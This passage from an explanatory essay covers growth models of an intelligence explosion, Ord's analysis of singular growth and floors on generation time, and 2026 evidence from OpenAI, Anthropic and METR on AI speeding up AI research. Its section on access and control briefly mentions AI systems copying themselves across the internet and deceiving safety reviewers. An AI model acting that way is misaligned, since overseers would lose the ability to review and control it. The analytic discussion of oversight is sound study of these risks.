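- λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among many people. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.
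- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists call fishing out. If β is 1, then once technology has doubled, the same researchers produce only half the percentage growth they did before.

If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, percentage growth keeps falling. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to their growing populations.

AI offers another way to get more researchers. Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people, and let A now stand for their efficiency, meaning how much work they get out of a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power devoted to research, the AI workforce is L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

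dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the supply of computing power stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant and can be renamed k. That leaves the standard equation, with

r = 1 + λ − β

So r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Each time efficiency doubles, the AI workforce also doubles, and r is above 1 if the extra workers more than make up for the harder problems.

For example, if λ = 0.5 and β = 1, then r is 0.5. A doubled workforce raises the percentage growth rate by 41 per cent, but the harder problems halve it, leaving it at 71 per cent of its previous value, so progress slows. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.5. The doubled workforce doubles the growth rate and the harder problems reduce it by only 29 per cent, so growth is 41 per cent faster than before. These two cases are the first and last rows of the table, and their values are illustrations, not estimates.

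### What the historical data suggest about r

Historical data can be used to estimate which case is closer to reality. In Jones's model, growth is steady when the number of researchers rises just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems, so the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research inputs equals λ/β. If research inputs had grown by 20 per cent a year and the quality of algorithms by 30 per cent, the ratio would be 1.5, and r would be above 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to judge whether the loop explodes.

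Epoch AI points to a difficulty with λ, which is that past estimates may not apply to a takeoff. The historical record comes from human research groups that grew over years, whereas automation could multiply the workforce in months. If researchers added all at once get in each other's way more than those added gradually, λ would be lower in a takeoff than in the past, and so would r.

The data are also poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive but highly uncertain evidence that returns to software research are large enough for an explosion. It attributes this uncertainty to weak data and badly specified models, and calls for experiments. A commenter doubted that approach too, and asked why nobody was studying the tasks an AI researcher would have to do and the obstacles to automating them.

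Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) ask in a rough research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, whether progress would accelerate through each of three feedback loops: better software, better chip technology and more chip production. A sudden takeoff would depend mostly on the software loop, which has the shortest delays.

### More workers or better ones

Defining A as efficiency makes the mathematics manageable, but Ord notes that the resulting model describes a labour explosion, in which the same computing power runs more and more AI researchers of roughly human ability. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but says somebody still has to model an actual intelligence explosion.

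*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that a model counting only the quantity of labour implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper treats this as implausible and divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. An AI system could become a thousand times more efficient and still be unable to choose a good research question.

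Getting better at tasks is also different from getting better at improving. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, uses "improver" to mean the mechanism that proposes changes to an AI system, evaluates them and decides which to keep. A fixed improver can produce a series of better systems without getting any better at finding the next improvement. The standard equation assumes there is no such difference, because A stands for both what is being improved and what does the improving.

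### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the standard equation, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this follows from the particular form of the equation. He replaces kA^r with any function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is the sum of all these small times, or

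∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity

If the sum is finite, growth is singular. The sum is finite for f(A) = A² and infinite for f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth. It is also infinite for f(A) = A × log A, even though this function rises faster than A. Growth is then doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially, but A never becomes infinite.

Such a law could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and they learned from each other, so that each one's contribution rose slightly, with the logarithm of A. Kurzweil justified the form in the same way. He found it more plausible than the standard equation with r above 1 because it never reaches infinity. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he said it was hard to see how anyone could get infinite knowledge "from a finite world".

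A rising growth rate does not by itself show that growth is singular. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would pass a thousand times its starting value within a year, but it would not become infinite at any finite time.

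In a smooth equation, only a narrow band of functions gives growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time. Ord admits that this would be interesting but of little importance if AI really did improve smoothly.

### Improvement comes in rounds

AI improves in steps, because a human or machine must design and train a better system before that system can start work on its successor. Ord compares this with feedback from a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker. The sound has to cross the room before the microphone can pick it up and the speaker can amplify it again, so the volume rises in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is too short to hear, and a smooth equation describes the rise well enough. A round of AI development may last months, so a smooth equation may describe it less well.

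Modeling improvement as separate rounds changes the result. Suppose capability A starts at 2 and each round adds A². The next four levels are 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but if every round takes the same time, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A² with time measured in rounds, reaches infinity after half a round, before the first improved system would exist.

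A process made of rounds can reach infinity only by completing infinitely many of them in a finite time. Ord proves that reaching infinity requires two conditions, both of which must hold. The generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite, which he calls the Zeno condition, and A must grow beyond every bound as the rounds go on.

Rounds that shrink towards zero length are not sufficient by themselves. If the first round takes 24 months, the second 24/2, the third 24/3 and so on, the rounds become arbitrarily short, but their total length grows without limit. A thousand of them take about 15 years and a million take about 29. This process therefore never reaches infinity, however much each round adds.

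However, even very small gains per round are enough for growth to become infinite if the rounds shorten only slightly faster. In Ord's example, the length of round n falls as 1/n^1.01, and the amount it adds falls as 1/n. This process is singular, and with a first round of 24 months it would reach infinity after about 200 years. But after the first century, A would have risen by only about 69 times what the first round added. Singular growth can therefore be slower for a very long time than growth that never becomes infinite, so knowing whether growth is singular doesn't tell us whether a takeoff would be sudden.

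### A floor of three months

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described the best-known case of shrinking rounds. Computing speeds were doubling at regular intervals. If AI programs did the work behind those doublings, each doubling would make the programs twice as fast, and the next would take half as long. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the second takes 12, the third 6 and the fourth 3. The total time approaches 48 months, when speed becomes infinite in the model.

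Now suppose everything else stays the same, but no round can take less than three months, because chip factories need time to make the new design or a training run cannot be shortened further.

| Rounds completed | Speed, compared with the start | Month, with no floor | Month, with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
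| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 48 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 51 |
| 9 | 512 | 47.9 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 63 |

At 48 months, the version without a floor has gone to infinity, while the version with a floor has reached 32 times its starting speed. A year later, the version with a floor has reached 512 times its starting speed. From month 42 onwards, its speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth at a very high rate.

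Ord thinks some floor is likely. Loops that improve AI can take seconds (adjusting the software around a model), months (redesigning its main training) or decades (replacing the machines that print chips). The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. An AI agent that keeps rewriting its own software tools while the underlying model stays the same might improve somewhat, but he thinks it is very unlikely to take off towards infinity.

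Eth and Davidson (2025) considered a loop in which AI finds ways to shorten its own training, so that each generation takes less time than the last. This loop is the most promising route to singular growth because it directly reduces the generation time. Ord notes that Eth and Davidson do not suggest the improvements could continue forever, and he too expects training time to reach a minimum.

The argument for a floor on how long a round of AI development takes is a judgement about engineering. Nobody has proved that a round must take a day, let alone three months. The claim that some floor exists is much safer than any estimate of its length, but how sudden a takeoff could be depends on that length. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and for the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable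 answers.

### Why data from the early stages cannot settle it

Through month 45, the two versions of Solomonoff's example are identical. An observer would have seen speed rise sixteenfold and each round take half as long as the one before, but could not have told from those figures whether a floor lay ahead. More generally, whether growth is singular depends on the curve's entire future course, and weak growth over one stretch can be offset by stronger growth over another. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

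He thinks such measurements have some value. If doubling A more than doubles its rate of increase, that is some evidence for an explosion, and how far people have cut the generation time may be better evidence. But measurements of AI capability are rough, and near the boundary small differences decide the outcome.

The choice of scale matters too, because progress can look faster than exponential on one reasonable scale and not on another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating of players' strength. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, and those odds have risen exponentially. Singular growth depends less on the choice of scale, since a quantity reaches infinity on the same date as its logarithm.

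Some measures, however, can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. That time rises without limit as reliability approaches 100 per cent. At 100 per cent it is infinite, but this only means that the system has stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task. Physicists had a similar problem with black holes. Their equations gave infinities at the edge and the centre of a black hole, and it took them decades to establish that only the one at the edge came from the coordinates they were using.

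This matters for a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research group METR, which rates a system by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. Ord likens it to the time between mistakes. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality. Unlimited computing efficiency wouldn't guarantee broad ability either. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and AI might stop improving where no such check exists.

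### Where growth could level off

A floor on the generation time limits how fast A can grow, and something else may limit how high it can go. The usual sketch of this is the logistic curve,

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The second term hardly matters while A is small, so the curve looks exponential, but growth stops when A reaches K. Ord suggests that a real intelligence explosion might begin with exponential growth at the pace of human researchers, then speed up as automation shortens the rounds and the growth rate climbs, then settle into exponential growth at machine speed, and finally plateau.

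Ord lists several limits that could determine where the plateau falls. Physics limits computing in general. Silicon chips and the neural networks that run on them have their own limits, either of which may be far below what some other design could achieve. Training data may lack information about subjects that people seldom write down. The process could also stall much earlier because of a weakness in the AI that began it, or because the system has become so large and complicated that further changes no longer help.

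If the ceiling on an intelligence explosion depends on the hardware, the data or the starting system, two explosions could end at very different levels. This undermines the common assumption that an explosion, once started, must continue to the limits of intelligence itself and produce an all but omniscient machine.

The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the human population had also followed such a curve over most of the past million years, with a percentage growth rate roughly proportional to its size. A population that obeyed this rule exactly would become infinite at a finite date, but population growth has instead slowed since the 1960s.

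### How much growth would be enough

People who take an explosion seriously can accept nearly all of this. Eth and Davidson's argument doesn't require infinite growth, and their best reply to Ord is that a rise of a few orders of magnitude before the curve flattens would be enough to transform the world. In the worked example, a thousandfold increase in speed takes just under 48 months with no floor on doubling time. The three-month floor prevents speed from reaching infinity but delays the thousandfold increase by only 15 months, to 63 months. At the original pace of one doubling every 24 months, the same increase would take 20 years.

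Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, strengthen the reply by adding more feedback loops. In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the feedback from software research need not be strong enough by itself. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. They also found that the result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

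Ord's argument applies to the word "singularity" in that result, but not to the fast growth before it. He says that AI could be dangerous without explosive growth. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

But the reply supports large gains better than sudden ones, if "sudden" means minutes to weeks. The standard equation does produce a burst that short near the end. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of twelve months, A takes more than three years to reach a thousand times its starting level, then about 38 days to go from a thousand to a million. Over those 38 days, the time per doubling falls from more than eleven days to about nine hours. If each round of development only doubled capability, a round of design, training and testing would eventually have to fit into a working day. A floor on the generation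 time would matter most during this burst.

A takeoff could also be sudden if a single round produced an enormous gain. A floor doesn't rule that out, because it limits how often improvements arrive, not how large they are. Capability would then stay level for three months and jump on the day the new system was ready. Ord mentions large jumps between models as a danger of recursive self-improvement, because society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Whether a single round could produce such a jump depends on how much one new design can achieve, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about. The growth equations take that amount as an input.

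The models therefore make the first step of the argument plausible, but they leave open whether the acceleration would sustain itself. In these models, the last step requires either very short rounds or one very large gain. Rapid growth over months or a few years has much weaker requirements.

### No variable for access or control

The equations contain capability or efficiency, the amount of labour and computing power, the two exponents and the generation time. They have no term for which networks an AI system can reach, what its operators allow it to do, or whether it obeys them. The same curve, even one that reaches a singularity in A, could describe either AI researchers that work inside a sealed data centre and hand every result to people for approval, or systems that have copied themselves across the internet.

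People's decisions can enter the equations indirectly. If a company spends at least a month reviewing each new system before letting it work on the next, no round can be shorter than a month, and the growth of A cannot be singular. Ord mentions speed limits and enforced pauses among the possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement. But in the model, such a rule holds only because the modeller assumes it does. The equations do not represent a company that skips the review because a competitor is catching up, or an AI system that deceives the reviewers.

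Faster research does make oversight harder. If a safety review takes six months and research runs ten times as fast as before, the field makes as much progress during the review as it used to make in five years. Whether people then lose control depends on whether the systems have to wait for the review's result.

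## Evidence from AI laboratories: how much AI speeds up AI research

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of how much of their own research AI does. These are relevant to the first step of the old-rules argument, that AI speeds up AI progress. Most are measures of the amount of work, such as tasks finished, code written or hours that AI systems ran. The growth equations use a rate of progress, which is harder to measure. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure it.

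### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their daily work to agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves. In its first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked.

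OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded by having another AI agent classify the outcomes of real requests from its researchers. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

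For OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), the company updated its method and estimated how often agents finished with no human help at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March | Finished without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
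| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautioned that their choices may have changed between March and October. If they had learned which jobs agents do well, the success rate would have risen even with the same agents. But OpenAI also found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, which would make the rise more impressive, and the figures don't separate the two effects.

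Agents seem to be weakest at deciding what to work on. In September, high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the output of OpenAI's agents. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

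Anthropic tested judgement more directly by taking difficult moments from real research sessions and checking whether Claude, its AI model, could pick a better next step than the human researcher. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. Picking the next step in someone else's project is easier than choosing the project, but it is a large part of researchers' daily work.

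### How Anthropic arrived at 26 per cent

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Anthropic counted Claude as leading a task when it did most of the work from a broad prompt and people only supervised. This is AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement.

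The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, chat messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of contribution. Anthropic weighted the tasks by the human working time they take.

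Over 90 per cent of the work reached the level of collaboration or higher, but none reached AL5. So the 26 per cent figure comes from a laboratory where people still supervise all the work the index covers.

The obvious weakness is that Claude graded Claude's work. A grader that rated one level too high would record collaboration as leadership, and the same bias could affect every category at once. This bias is less likely to distort the rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent than the 26 per cent figure itself, provided the grader was equally generous to both months' work.

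### Why a share of the work is not a rate of progress

If Claude took over 26 per cent of the work with no human time needed, and everything else went on as before, the laboratory would finish its old workload in 74 per cent of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). It would be 10 times as fast if AI took over 90 per cent of the work, and 20 times as fast at 95 per cent. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, and we can infer little from a share of 26 per cent about how soon AI will take those over.

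The calculation can also understate the gain, because AI speeds up tasks it doesn't lead and does work that nobody would have bothered with before. A researcher who used to run one experiment a week might now run ten, and a measure based on the old workload wouldn't count the other nine.

Counting code or experiments doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI points out that an improvement reaches a model only if somebody designs it, builds the evaluations, writes the infrastructure, catches the bugs and includes it in a main training run. As agents take over some of these steps, the remaining ones take up more of the researchers' effort and limit the pace of the whole process. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for agents suggest. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly.

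Checking results could become a bottleneck. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. Mathematicians can write many proofs in a form that a computer can check, but testing a proposed change to a training method usually requires an experiment.

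### What people believe about their own speed

Companies also ask their staff how much faster AI makes them, but there is good reason to distrust the answers. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use it, yet afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

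The tools in that trial date from early 2025, so we can infer little about current agents from the slowdown. METR had trouble repeating the experiment with newer tools because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem that grows as AI becomes more useful. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks on which they most wanted AI's help. In February 2026 METR estimated time savings of 18 per cent for developers who had returned from the first trial and 4 per cent for new recruits, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thought developers were probably benefiting more from AI than a year earlier, but considered its data weak evidence of how much more.

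The mistake the developers made in 2025 is still relevant to staff surveys. Anthropic cited one in its February 2026 report on the risks of its models. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that generation of models was very low, but mostly for other reasons.

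### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the rate of progress itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

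Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to standard tests than its competitors' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3.

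Identifying the cause of the acceleration was harder than measuring the speed. METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI would then explain a rise in speed from 1 to about 1.7, and other causes would explain the rest. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

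Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can examine mainly the trend in test scores, and a steeper trend could have many causes. The tests also consist of well-specified tasks, so progress on vaguer problems might be slower.

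Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

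Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

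I would take a speed-up at Anthropic as likely and its size as uncertain.

All the estimates in METR's range are above 1, and the company had reached a similar figure from its own data before METR finished.

### How a doubling can take ten times the labour

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is a researcher at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

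Cotra treats capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve only the algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing as before, the algorithms' contribution has to triple for total growth to double, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, their contribution has to be 2.5 times as large. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

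Labour is also only one ingredient of better algorithms, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in the sense that

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, output then doubles only if labour rises fourfold, and triples only if it rises ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the laboratory needs still more labour to keep the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold increase.

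She compares this to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which she finds surprisingly close to her own figure. That agreement should not count for much, because developers judged their own speed so badly in 2025. The tenfold figure also depends on the square root in her formula, and nobody knows whether that is right.

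### Whether more researchers can make up for too few chips

A laboratory that automates research can add AI researchers quickly, but automation does not by itself supply the chips they need for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a company minimising its costs will increase its computing power per researcher by σ per cent.

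If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and better-designed experiments can make up for having fewer of them. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon end up waiting for chips. At exactly 1 the relationship has the form that Cotra assumes. The differences are small at first and then become enormous. In a standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight, with the supply of chips fixed, research output changes as follows:

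| σ | With 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ implies for an explosion driven by software alone. If σ is above 1, the gain from extra researchers must outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems, as in the growth equations. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter because labour supplies only part of the research effort. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are, so growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

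They estimated σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) adjusted when relative prices changed. Their data have 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year, and combine headcounts, wages, the rental price of chips and estimates of the computing power used in training.

The first version of the model uses researchers and raw computing power as inputs. Over the period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so the two inputs look like strong substitutes.

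The second version replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. These experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper, because the models kept growing. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

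The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. Both versions have serious problems. If the first were right, accounting for model size should not have changed the result, but it reversed it. The second depends on a number that Whitfill and Wu did not have, so they took the one report they knew of, that OpenAI used a third as much computing power for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

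The bottleneck might be avoidable even if the second version is right. Researchers often try an idea on a small model and predict how it will work on a large one. Whitfill and Wu assume that skill at making these predictions stays the same. If AI systems became much better at it, a laboratory could learn as much from a small experiment as it now does from a large one, and so learn more with the same chips.

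OpenAI's staff seem to value computing power highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents, but only 30 per cent of its computing power. The company's records also suggest this. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power allotted to one kind of training on them fell by 59 per cent within a week. Researchers quickly used the freed chips for other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop.

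METR's result cannot settle the question. In the formula behind the table, a σ well below 0.5 would rule out even a doubling of research output. At 0.3, for example, unlimited labour would raise output by only about 35 per cent. At two thirds, output could double or triple but not more than quadruple. The speed-up METR measured is therefore compatible with a ceiling not far above it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

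### Whether the trend has bent upwards

METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, used to double about every seven months. The Next Web reports a more recent doubling time of about four months. These doubling times correspond to yearly growth of about 3.3 times and 8 times. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives similar rates of about 3 times a year before 2024 and about 10 times a year since.

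The post also gives an explanation that has little to do with AI doing research. Companies had been expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, and they could do so quickly because they started from a small base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of their computing budgets, it can grow only as fast as the budgets do, so the author expected progress to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

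The scores METR collected at Anthropic run to October 2026 and show no such slowdown yet. They are only weak evidence against the prediction, because they come from a different measure and a single company.

A single jump in capability can also make a fitted trend look steeper. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that data from released models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, and adding them helped to raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. If he is right, outsiders who rely on public models will notice an acceleration late.

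Current evidence suggests that the trend steepened some time between 2024 and late 2025, and that AI has probably become the main reason it stays steep. However, one year of data at roughly double the old rate fits a lasting shift to a faster but steady pace as well as it fits the early part of an explosion, in which the pace would keep rising.

### What forecasters make of it

Several forecasters assume that the acceleration will compound. Cotra writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures instead. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

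These dates are earlier than most forecasters expected. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes recursive self-improvement leading to superintelligence in 2027, which many readers thought was far too soon. Mowshowitz puts METR's finding several months ahead of that timeline. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Forecasters who have just underestimated a trend have a reason to revise their dates, but they can't infer from their error how much further the trend will go.

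The projections have weaknesses, some of which the forecasters acknowledge. Cotra calls hers naive, and Mowshowitz lists bottlenecks, mistaken estimates and a smaller impact than expected among the ways it could fail. Todd extrapolates from less than a year of data, graded by Claude, and assumes the trend will continue through the tasks that are hardest to automate. In August 2026, none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. If σ is well below 1, ten times more AI labour would bring very little further progress until the laboratories had more chips.

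The old-rules argument requires a sudden takeoff, in minutes to weeks. Even the fastest of these forecasts, Cotra's extrapolation, spans up to a year, and laboratories would train and test several generations of models in that time.

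## Evidence on limits: physics, computation, prediction and experiments

The third step of the old-rules argument is that the limits people assume AI has will stop holding once AI exceeds human ability. These limits range from the laws of physics to the time it takes to test a drug. In 2026, AI systems overturned several long-held beliefs about what is hard, but other limits did not change.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

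Every computer that discards information gives off heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that erasing one bit, a single 0 or 1, can produce at temperature T:

k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, around 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. A more intelligent machine with the same power supply would have the same maximum. Cooling it wouldn't help overall, because even a perfect refrigerator uses as much energy as the colder machine saves. A computer could escape the limit by never erasing anything, but nobody has built a practical computer that works this way.

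Yudkowsky used this figure in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to show how much room the law leaves. He assumed the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, each active roughly once a second. The limit then allows about 70 million erasures per activation. A brain a million times as fast would still have about 70 per activation, which he thought was enough, so he put brains around six orders of magnitude above the minimum. The estimate is rough because the activity rates he found ranged from 0.003 to 10 per second.

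The programmer Jacob Cannell disputes this in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He argues that a synapse does something closer to multiplication than to flipping a switch, and that multiplication takes far more energy. Moving signals along wires also uses energy. He concludes that brains are already near the efficiency limit for conventional computers, so an AI could not become vastly more efficient just by rewriting its own code.

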